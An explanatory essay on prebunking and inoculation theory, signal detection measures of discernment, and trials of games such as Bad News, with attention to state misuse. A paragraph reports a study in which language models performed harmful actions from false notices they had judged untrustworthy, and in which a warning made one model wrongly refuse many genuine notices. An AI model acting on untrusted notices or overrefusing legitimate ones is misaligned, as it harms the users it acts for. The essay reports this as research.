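# Prebunking by AI assistants and the risk of state persuasion

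## What prebunking is and how inoculation is meant to work

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique, and refuting or explaining it, before they encounter it. Most of it draws on inoculation theory, which social psychologists developed in the early 1960s. According to the theory, people who are forewarned and shown a weakened version of an argument, along with its refutation, become more resistant to the full-strength argument later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. Twitter adopted the word in 2020 for its attempt to preempt false information about voting by mail (Boman, 2021). AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now both write these warnings and deliver them in millions of separate conversations.

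Prebunking can protect people from falsehood, but it can also protect a government from criticism. Suppose a health ministry expects a false rumour that its new vaccine causes infertility. It can warn the public that the rumour is coming and explain why it is wrong. But if the ministry learns that a newspaper is about to report, accurately, that officials ignored a safety warning, it can use the same method. It can warn the public that hostile outlets will soon accuse it, describe their story, and give reasons to think the story is misleading. The two messages would look much the same to a citizen. Whether they affect people differently depends on how inoculation works, and the evidence on that begins with experiments about toothbrushing and chest X-rays.

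### McGuire's experiments

Inoculation theory comes from William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he chose four health beliefs that students accepted as truisms: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, that penicillin has been a great benefit, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor once a year. McGuire reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against what they already believe, and that they avoid arguments against truisms almost completely. They end up very sure of the belief but with no practice in defending it, like a person raised in a germ-free environment.

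The 168 students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for selecting senior government staff. They read messages of about 600 words and underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph, a task McGuire set partly to hide the persuasion. Some messages attacked a belief, while others defended it, either by giving reasons for it (a supportive defence) or by raising two objections and refuting them in detail (a refutational defence). For example, one refutational message about yearly visits to the doctor dealt with the objections that universal check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Another dealt with hypochondria and the temptation to put off seeing a doctor until the next routine date. With two versions, McGuire could attack a belief using either the objections the student had just seen refuted or a new pair. Afterwards, the students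 rated their own beliefs on a 15-point scale.

| What the students read | Mean belief (1 to 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

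A one-page attack lowered belief scores by two and a half points, though hardly anyone had thought to question those beliefs before. Refuting objections in advance prevented almost all of that loss when the attack used the same objections, but none of it when the attack used new ones. Earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, had found protection against new objections as well. This one took place in a single sitting, and McGuire guessed that people need time to develop defences of their own. Without an attack, supporting arguments raised belief to 13.48, more than any other defence did, but they gave little protection when an attack came. How convinced people look right after a message is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist a later attack.

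The basic finding has mostly held after sixty years. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first published inoculation experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities, waiting two to seven days before the attack. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among students who had read only supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Inoculation clearly protected belief in the value of investing in education better than no treatment did, but for the benefits of antibiotics, where the researchers reused texts from the original study, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

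Both experiments used beliefs that the researchers had chosen because they were undisputed. McGuire expected different results for controversial beliefs, because people who hold them already know that they need arguments and might avoid a message that reminds them of the other side's best points. Much of what a government would want to prebunk is controversial, so applying the laboratory result to that use requires some caution.

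### From warning to resistance

Inoculation usually starts with a forewarning. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) gives sample wording that begins "You have the right position on this issue" and then warns that other people will try to change the reader's mind, perhaps with strong arguments. The forewarning is meant to produce what researchers call threat, a sense that one's belief is open to attack. Despite the name, the motivation to defend the belief seems to matter more than fear. Once a reader feels enough threat to start defending the belief, more threat does not seem to bring more resistance. A writer can leave out the forewarning, because seeing an objection to one's own view also produces some threat. When a message contains both, most of the threat comes from the forewarning.

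The writer then presents the weakened example, which consists of two or three objections stated strongly enough that readers take them seriously, but not so strongly that readers are persuaded. The writer refutes them immediately, which gives readers a ready answer and shows them how to answer other objections. In McGuire's account, readers then think of further objections and replies on their own. Later researchers, whose work Compton reviews, found that people also talk more about the issue after inoculation, and that this talk adds to their resistance.

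All of this assumes that the reader already holds the belief being protected. Compton points out that for someone on the other side, the objections seem to reassure and the refutation seems to threaten. Prebunking a rumour for someone who already believes it is, in effect, an attempt to change that person's mind.

Finally, inoculation depends on memory, which received less attention in the original theory. A refutation is of little use if the reader has forgotten it by the time the attack comes. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that how much people remembered of an inoculation was a better predictor of how long its effect lasted than how motivated they felt to resist.

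### Kinds of prebunking

Debunking corrects a false claim after people have met it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) notes that fact-checks rarely reach everyone who saw the original claim, and that many of the people they do reach don't believe them. Acting early also matters because people come to believe a statement more as they hear it repeated, and *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest increases come with the first few exposures. Prebunking happens before people meet the claim, so somebody has to predict what is coming.

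Claim-based prebunking makes that prediction outright and refutes a particular expected claim. A message of this type, for an invented election, might run:

> Before polling day you may see posts falsely claiming that you can vote by text message. The election office counts only paper ballots, cast at a polling station or sent by mail. The posts look convincing because they copy the office's logo, which anyone can do.

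Technique-based prebunking teaches people to recognise a way of misleading, whatever the topic:

> Some posts use frightening or angry words to make you react before you think. They might call a "serious accident" a "horrific accident", though nothing about the accident has changed. When a headline upsets you, it can help to put it in plain words and see what it actually reports.

McGuire's table already shows the trade-off between claim-based and technique-based prebunking. A refutation aimed at known objections works well against those objections but can fail against others, so a campaign facing unpredictable rumours might prefer to teach techniques. Technique training can also help with material that contains no false statement. van der Linden and colleagues cite a newspaper headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The report was accurate as far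 as it went, but the headline implied that the vaccine caused the death, which nobody had evidence for at the time. A lesson on mistaking sequence for cause would have applied directly, whereas a claim-based message would have had little to refute.

Inoculation against techniques is broader than inoculation against specific content, but it seems to be somewhat weaker. Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found larger effects for inoculation against specific content, and they suggest that people find such content easier to remember and recognise. Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique training is inoculation in McGuire's sense at all. McGuire's messages got people to bolster a particular belief, whereas a lesson about emotional language only helps them notice that a message is manipulative. They may notice that and still be influenced.

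Prebunking can also be passive or active. Passive forms give people something to read or watch, like the two messages above, while active forms have them do part of the work. In the online game *Bad News*, the player takes the role of a fake-news producer and tries out six common techniques on a simulated social network. There is little evidence that this effort helps people retain the lesson. McGuire's first experiment included both writing and reading versions, and according to Fransen and colleagues, the results were the same.

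### Decay and boosters

Maertens and colleagues tested three of these forms in five preregistered experiments with 11,759 participants in the United States, following them for up to about a month. The first was a passive, claim-based text about the scientific consensus on climate change. The second was *Bad News*, which is active and technique-based. The third was a passive video about emotional language, which was 30 seconds long in the later experiments. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

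| Form | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured in the booster experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

In the text experiment, participants estimated what share of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet (the right answer is 97%). A misleading petition against the consensus lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had read the inoculation first, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition. The message therefore changed people's estimates as well as protecting against the petition, which is unsurprising because the researchers had plainly stated the consensus on the same page.

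The game had the largest initial effect, but that effect also faded fastest. However, almost half of the participants due to return after a month did not, and the remaining sample was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. The study measured how reliable people judged misleading posts to be, and researchers dispute whether lower ratings reflect better judgement or general scepticism.

According to the paper's discussion section, the videos' effect stops being significant within the first two weeks, but the largest long-term experiment still found a significant effect at 29 days. A likely explanation is that everyone in that experiment took the rating test immediately after the video as well as a month later. Maertens and colleagues count such testing as a kind of booster, which people who watch a video in ordinary life don't get.

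The booster results are the best clue to what causes the decay. One booster video used emotional music and warnings about manipulation but explained nothing, and it did not detectably raise motivation or memory. Another left out the alarming material and repeated the explanation. It improved memory, and the people who saw it showed the largest effect after a month (0.44). Repeating the text also improved memory, but the gain in resistance over a single reading was not statistically significant. The evidence that boosters help people remember is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much extra protection better memory provides.

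Most of the loss came early, as on an ordinary forgetting curve. This counts against McGuire's guess that resistance grows in the days after treatment, at least for these materials. It also means that lasting protection requires repeating the lesson. An assistant that people consult every day would be a convenient way to repeat this or any other lesson.

### The truth of the protected belief

Inoculation does not require the protected belief to be true. People feel threatened when someone challenges what they believe, whether or not they are right. A refutation works if the reader finds it convincing, and people remember bad arguments along with good ones. At the end of each of McGuire's sessions, the students learned that the messages had been written "strictly for propaganda purposes", with no necessary regard for evidence or expert opinion. Fransen and colleagues likewise told their participants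 afterwards that neither the defences nor the attacks were based on the truth. Both sets of messages still protected beliefs. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors no longer recommend for the general public.

Researchers have also used inoculation openly to defend opinions and brands. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) applied it to a controversial issue in marketing and found that every defence they tried conferred resistance, though refutation again worked better than support. Einwiller and Johar (2013) tested it on behalf of an electronics discounter facing an accusation. Consumers who strongly opposed the company or did not identify with it formed fewer negative beliefs and were less inclined to spread the accusation if they had read an inoculation message. The researchers describe the accusation as invalid, but a company facing a valid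 accusation could send the same kind of message.

*To Protect Brands, Immunize Consumers Against Bad News*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a related but looser method that uses questions instead of refutations. Researchers asked some consumers of Amazon, Nike and Facebook how resistant they were to negative news about the brand, then showed them such news a week or two later. Those consumers were far more likely to stay with the brand than people who had not answered such questions. The effect appeared for all three brands, with fictional news about Amazon and Nike and a real story about Apple attacking Facebook's privacy practices.

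Truth may still matter indirectly. A refutation of an accurate report is liable to be discredited when documents or witnesses appear, while a refutation of a false rumour is not. But that correction has to come from outsiders such as journalists, courts or rival experts, and inoculation can make people less receptive to them in advance. Compton lists source derogation among its side effects, meaning that people think less of whoever attacks their belief. Inoculation can also weaken useful distrust. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) mentions a field study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which people who distrusted the US government's motives were less likely to go on believing retracted misinformation about the war. Their suspicion protected them against falsehood, and a campaign that taught people to discount the government's critics would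 have weakened that protection.

Teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques avoids part of the problem because it defends no particular claim, but it includes no check on whether claims are true. In video experiments by Maertens and colleagues, each news story had a neutral and a manipulative version that conveyed the same message, and participants did well if they rated the second as more manipulative. This isolates sensitivity to wording. By the same standard, an accurate report of a scandal would count as manipulative if it used furious language, while a false official statement in a calm tone would pass.

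Whoever composes the warning therefore has to check that it is true, and with AI several parties share this responsibility. An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text, and that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The operator, which offers the assistant to the public, is often a different organization from the developer. For example, a health ministry that offers an assistant on its website is an operator. It chooses the assistant's source material and writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation and that users normally do not see.

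In AI-written prebunking, a model drafts the message, and ministry officials can read the draft before they publish it. In AI-delivered prebunking, the model gives the warning in conversation and answers the user's replies, usually without anyone at the ministry checking what it says first. The ministry might instruct the assistant to rely on its fact sheets and, when someone asks about side effects, to warn them about three current rumours. If the third rumour is true, the assistant may repeat the ministry's refutation in every such conversation, and users who cannot see the system prompt have no direct way to find out why.

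## How to measure better judgement separately from more doubt

After a prebunking message, people usually rate false stories as less believable. They may have become better at telling true from false, or they may just doubt everything more. A test with only false stories can't distinguish these, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a similar example with faces. A participant who claims to recognise all 25 faces from an earlier list may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of them and say "yes" to every face.

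Researchers therefore mix true items with false ones and analyse the answers with signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s. It separates how well a person can distinguish two kinds of thing from how readily they give one answer rather than the other. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from the 1940s, when radiologists were disturbed to find that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because some of them needed less evidence than others before they called a patient ill.

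### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A reader who has to call each headline true or false will find some more suspicious than others. False headlines seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some true stories sound absurd and some false ones sound dull. The reader sets a threshold of suspicion and calls every headline above it false.

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of false headlines that the reader calls false. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of true headlines that the reader calls false. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the reader rejects more headlines of both kinds. *H* can rise without *F* rising only if true and false headlines become easier for the reader to tell apart.

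The standard version of the theory assumes that the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and that both curves are equally wide. A function called *z* converts a rate into a distance along such a curve, in standard deviations: *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first, *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discernment as the distance between the centres of the two curves. At 0, the reader cannot tell true from false. The second, *c*, measures response bias as the distance between the reader's threshold and the point midway between the curves. A reader with a negative *c* leans toward calling things false, and one with a positive *c* leans toward accepting them.

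Some papers define a hit the other way round, as calling a true item true, including *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the registered plan for a large reanalysis of such studies. This doesn't change *d'*, but it reverses the sign of *c*, so a positive value means more scepticism. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for *c*. Even Wixted's encyclopedia entry uses both signs for a readiness to say "yes", negative in its main example and positive in its table. Anyone comparing studies has to check the sign convention in each before concluding that a programme made people more doubtful.

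### Two programmes that catch the same number of falsehoods

Suppose people call 70% of false headlines and 20% of true headlines false before any training. The false-alarm rate of 0.20 puts their threshold 0.842 standard deviations above the average true headline, and the hit rate of 0.70 puts it 0.524 standard deviations below the average false one. The distance between the two averages, *d'*, is therefore 1.366 standard deviations.

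Two imaginary programmes both raise the hit rate to 80%. Programme A leaves the false-alarm rate at 20%, while Programme B raises it to 30%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to a feed of 1,000 items, of which 50 are false.

| | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* | False items caught (of 50) | True items wrongly rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 35 | 190 |
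| Programme A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 40 | 190 |
| Programme B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 40 | 285 |

Only programme A improves discernment. Programme B lowers people's threshold for calling a headline false, without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. The programmes would look equally good in a study that tested only false headlines, because both raise the share of false headlines people spot by ten percentage points.

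Under Programme A, *c* falls from 0.16 to 0.00, although people reject no more true headlines than before. Their threshold has stayed where it was relative to true headlines, but false headlines now seem more suspicious, which moves the midpoint from which *c* is measured. For this reason, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, warn that a change in measured bias does not prove that people have moved their threshold. It helps to look at the false-alarm rate as well.

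In this example the raw percentages lead to the same conclusion as *d'* because the numbers are symmetrical, but often they don't. Wixted compares one participant with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 with another with rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a *d'* of about 2.0, but on a test with equal numbers of each kind of item, the first gets 84% right and the second only 74%, because the second is much readier to say "yes".

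Results like Programme A's do occur. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course that taught analysts to spot AI-generated images. The analysts' *d'* rose by 0.36, even though the training set contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught them merely to answer "AI" more often. They also leaned slightly more toward answering "AI" (*c* fell by 0.12), but that shift was small enough to be chance.

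### Why the share of false items matters

In the 1,000-item feed, people who complete Programme B reject 5 more false items than people who had no programme, but they also wrongly reject 95 more true ones. Only 40 of the 325 items they reject are false. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of true and false headlines, the same changes in rates would produce equal numbers of extra correct and wrong rejections.

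Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, make this argument about social media, where outright falsehoods are rare compared with true content. A programme that looks effective when tested only on false items can do net harm, because most of the doubt it adds is about true ones. They add that some disinformation campaigns may aim to create this general distrust. Programme B could therefore serve a government that wants people to discount the press.

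B produces 95 wrong rejections for five catches, so it does more good than harm only if believing a falsehood is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth. That is plausible for a rumour that a poison cures an illness, but much less so for ordinary political news. In general, the best threshold depends on the ratio of true items to false ones, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in each, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work. Guay and colleagues want researchers to state such weights before they run an experiment, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to suit the result.

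These calculations assume that people behave in their feeds as they do in a test, which is doubtful. Someone who believed all 1,000 items would make only 50 mistakes, while the untrained reader in the table makes 205. People probably set a stricter threshold for believing an item when they know a test is full of fakes than when they read the news. That is a reason to run tests with a realistic proportion of false items instead of applying rates from a test in which half the items are false.

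### ROC curves and AUC

*d'* is independent of response bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, moving the threshold alone can change *d'*. The formula also gives no finite value for a person who catches every falsehood or wrongly rejects no true item, because *z* is infinite at 1 and at 0. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind.

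Ratings offer a way around most of this. When people rate each headline from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), an analyst can treat every point on the scale as a possible threshold. The analyst first counts only ratings of 1 as "false" and works out *H* and *F*, then counts ratings of 1 and 2, then 1 to 3, and so on. In a model by Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, where the curves for true and false items lie one standard deviation apart, this gives:

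| Ratings counted as "false" | *H* | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1–2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1–3 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1–4 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1–5 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Plotting *H* against *F* for each row produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false has points on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The curve bows further above the diagonal as discernment improves. Someone who becomes more doubtful but no more discerning moves along the same curve.

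The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this picture as a number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, AUC can be calculated from *d'*. In the worked example, it is about 0.83 before training, 0.88 after Programme A and 0.83 after Programme B.

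### Why the discernment gap misleads

Many prebunking studies report the discernment gap, which is the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false items, instead of *d'* or AUC. Guay and colleagues describe the gap as the usual measure of discernment, and using it is clearly better than testing false items alone. However, the gap also depends on how people use the rating scale.

Higham and colleagues illustrate this with Higham's own marking. He moved from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. After talking to British colleagues, he re-marked his first batch, aiming for an average of about 62%. He thought no worse of any essay than before, and had only changed the mark he gave to essays of a given quality.

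The same thing can happen with headlines. In the model, people use six thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring scale points, to turn their impressions into ratings. Higham and colleagues moved only the thresholds and kept the curves for true and false items one standard deviation apart, so discernment never changed.

| How people use the 7-point scale | Mean rating, true items | Mean rating, false items | Discernment gap |
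|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds spread out, no bias | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.997 |
| More evidence needed for a high rating | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.184 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, no bias | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.180 |

People in the second row differ from those in the first only in being more sceptical, yet their gap is nearly a fifth larger. General scepticism can therefore be mistaken for better judgement, and it is the side effect that a prebunking trial most needs to rule out. This seems to have happened at least once. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed a published trial of the game *Bad News*, they found that the gap had grown but AUC had not detectably changed.

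Guay and colleagues recommend looking at true and false items separately once the gap has changed. That would identify the sceptics, whose ratings of true items are far lower, but not the people in the third row. Compared with the first row, they rate true items higher and false items lower, as they should after a successful programme, but only because they give more extreme answers. A lesson that made people more confident without making them more accurate could more than double the gap in this way.

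AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three rows because it depends on the order of the ratings, not their numerical values. Researchers who have kept each participant's ratings can calculate it without running a new experiment. Published averages are not enough to calculate it, so for readers who have only those, a larger gap in an older study is weak evidence that discernment improved.

### What a good test needs

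A good measure only helps if the true test items resemble the false ones in topic, style and source. If the false items are lurid posts and the true ones are dry agency reports, people can score well by rejecting whatever sounds lurid, but they will also reject a lurid report that is accurate.

The test items also should not follow the training too closely. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, the researchers in the first large study of *Bad News* wrote three false items, each using a technique the game teaches, and took two true items from real news. A player who did better afterwards may have learned to recognise those techniques without getting better at judging falsehoods outside the game. With only two true items, a person's false-alarm rate can also only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

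Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, point out that people accept claims more readily when the claims fit what they already think. They propose including both congenial and uncongenial items, with true and false ones in each group, and calculating *c* separately for the two groups. The difference between the two values measures this bias, which a programme could make worse while *d'* and overall *c* stay the same. For a government campaign, it would make sense to separate items that flatter the government from items that embarrass it. If people became more doubtful only about the embarrassing items, the campaign would be protecting the government even if discernment improved.

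All of these measures compare people's answers with a key that lists which items are true, so they are only as accurate as the key. If a ministry wrongly lists an accurate report as a false rumour, people who believe the ministry and reject the report will score more hits, and *d'* will go up. A ministry should therefore not write the key for a test of its own campaign.

Many tests are also poorly timed. The effects of prebunking usually weaken within weeks, and an early test can act as a booster, so the cleanest design tests some participants immediately and others only after a delay.

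Finally, people's ratings of whether information is true can be a poor guide to what they do with it. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans distinguished true from false political information quite accurately when asked whether it was true. They were more reluctant to say they would share items than to call them true, but their answers about sharing distinguished true from false no better than chance.

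AI assistants show a similar split between ratings and actions. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models that could make simulated payments, send messages and change calendars. Models given no warning carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests in false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. A forewarning cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%. If refusing a false notice counts as a hit and refusing a genuine one as a false alarm, *d'* fell from about 1.78 to 1.43. The warning made the model much more cautious but, by this measure, less discerning in its actions, even though warnings had made the models' ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones.

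Asking for a rating can change behaviour. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. People may react the same way, since a question about accuracy reminds them to think about accuracy. A trial meant to measure what people share or do should observe at least some participants without first asking them for ratings.

### How well people judge news already

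How much a programme can improve people's judgement depends on how good it is to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The participants rated the accuracy of true news and of false news, most of which came from fact-checking sites, without any training beforehand.

On average, people told true news from false news well, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, a different measure from *d'*). They also erred toward doubt. Pfänder and Altay measured how far ratings of true news fell short of full belief and how far ratings of false news fell short of full disbelief, and found that the shortfall was 0.32 standard deviations larger for true news. In the studies with data on individuals, about 80% of participants rated true news above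 false news on average, and about 59% doubted true news more than they believed false news.

People distinguished true stories from false ones about equally well whether or not the stories suited their political side, but they were considerably more sceptical of stories that didn't suit it (a difference of 0.78).

The discernment figure is a standardised version of the gap that Higham and colleagues criticise. Pfänder and Altay had only average ratings for many studies, so they could not calculate a better measure for every study. For the studies with individual ratings, they also calculated *d'* and *c*, and the main findings held. The flaw is also less serious here than in a trial, because the question is whether people can tell true from false at all, and a change in how people use the scale cannot create a gap where there is no discernment.

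If people already doubt true news more than they believe false news, a programme like B increases the more common mistake. Pfänder and Altay conclude that getting people to accept true news may achieve more than getting them to reject false news.

That conclusion depends on the choice of headlines. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and the ones they label false may be easier to spot than most false claims. Three of the papers instead used headlines collected from news outlets as they appeared, which people judged soon after publication. In those studies, all from the United States, participants showed lower discernment and leaned toward belief instead of doubt. A government that prebunks breaking stories is dealing with new headlines like these, so it can't assume its audience is already too sceptical.

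## What trials of games, videos and texts found

Psychologists disagree about whether prebunking makes people better at telling true from false or only more doubtful, and the dispute began with two online games. More than a million people have played *Bad News*. The UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations supported *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 rumours.

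In a typical trial, people rate some social media posts, play the game and then rate posts again. The first trials found that players trusted false posts less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games worked. The researchers paid less attention to how players rated true posts. In 2020, one team showed players 18 false posts and three true ones but left the true ones out of its published results.

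### The reanalysis of the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the raw data from that trial and others, reported in five papers. They measured discernment with AUC and response bias with a separate index, which runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Trial | Players | AUC before and after | Response bias before and after |
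|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91* | −0.09, 0.04* |
| *Bad News*, 2020, 21 posts | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24* |
| *Bad News*, 2020, post set A | 480 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.36* |
| *Bad News*, 2020, post set B | the same 480 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, experiment 1 | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14* |
| *Bad News*, 2021, experiment 2 | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20* |
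| *Go Viral!*, 2021, study 1 | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90* | 0.03, 0.13* |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, study 2 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89* | 0.05, 0.21* |

Players gave significantly more "false" answers in seven of the eight comparisons. Their discernment improved significantly in only three, and there are reasons to discount each of those.

In the 2019 trial, the true posts were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Before the game, players rated these 6.1 out of 7 for reliability on average. Few players were likely to start doubting them, so a general rise in scepticism would have shown up only in the ratings of false posts, where it would look like better judgement. The first 2020 trial used more obscure true posts, such as one about the Super Bowl's television ratings, and players became more doubtful of both true and false posts.

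In the first *Go Viral!* study, AUC rose by just 0.01. In the second, it rose by 0.03, compared with 0.02 in a group that played Tetris.

Still, the table is weaker evidence against the games than the reanalysis's title suggests. AUC never fell among players, and three of the trials without a significant gain had fewer than 100 players, too few to reliably detect a change of 0.02 or 0.03. In the four trials with a Tetris group, players gained 0.01 to 0.03 more than that group. The data therefore fit a very small improvement about as well as none, while the increase in doubt is much clearer.

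Other researchers then collected new data. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found that the game made Canadian undergraduates more likely to call posts false but had little if any effect on their ability to tell true posts from false ones. They note that players may have used the rating scale differently without believing true posts any less. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) reported that several prominent interventions reduced belief in falsehoods but also raised scepticism. They tested measures such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, so their result bears on inoculation only indirectly.

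The main exception was a trial in India, in which Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023) gave *Bad News* to 1,002 people recruited through universities. Discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in any Western trial of that game. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even if the game had no effect.

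Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar trial with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them. Neither discernment nor response bias changed significantly. People who saw the headlines in the original order showed somewhat more doubt after the game, but those who saw the reverse order showed no such change. With only two true headlines in each test, a result can depend heavily on which two the researchers pick.

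This makes the large Indian effect doubtful but does not rule out a small one, because Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample that could reliably detect only effects of 0.30 or more. Their study also had no comparison group and used headlines that were several years old.

Seabrooke and colleagues are too quick to dismiss another favourable result, a rise in average AUC from 0.87 to 0.91 among 516 Swedish school students who played *Bad News*. They call the rise negligible because the effect size was 0.06, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the averages. AUC runs from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, and a rise of 0.04 would be an effect of at least 0.08. If the students' scores varied about as much as those in the 2019 trial, the effect would be about 0.2, which is small but not negligible. However, the Swedish trial had no comparison group either, so the game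 may not account for all of the rise.

### Two syntheses with opposite answers

Single trials are often small, so researchers have combined their results. In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies of games, videos and texts, with 42,530 participants in total, and found a modest improvement in discernment of 0.20 standard deviations.

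However, only 12 of the 42 studies reported discernment, and 35 measured effects immediately after the intervention. Seabrooke and colleagues add that for the game studies in both reviews, Lu and colleagues also found mostly lower trust in real news. The two reviews' findings therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

Two later syntheses used signal detection theory to analyse individual participants' answers, but reached opposite conclusions. They are *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) and *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun and colleagues, 2025).

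| | Simchon and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 33 | 30 |
| Participants | 37,025 | 30,530 |
| What they combined | Inoculation experiments, including games and videos | Inoculation, media literacy training, accuracy prompts, payment for correct answers and other methods |
| Where the data came from | Their own research group | A search of four databases |
| Discernment after inoculation | Better | No better |
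| Response bias after inoculation | No change | More "false" answers |

The two syntheses have similar totals, but the second, by Sun and colleagues, supports a much less secure conclusion about inoculation than its total suggests. Every experiment in the first synthesis tested inoculation. In the second, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis were in inoculation groups. The extended analysis had 2,711 out of 30,530, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback. Media literacy training had nearly three times as many people as inoculation alone.

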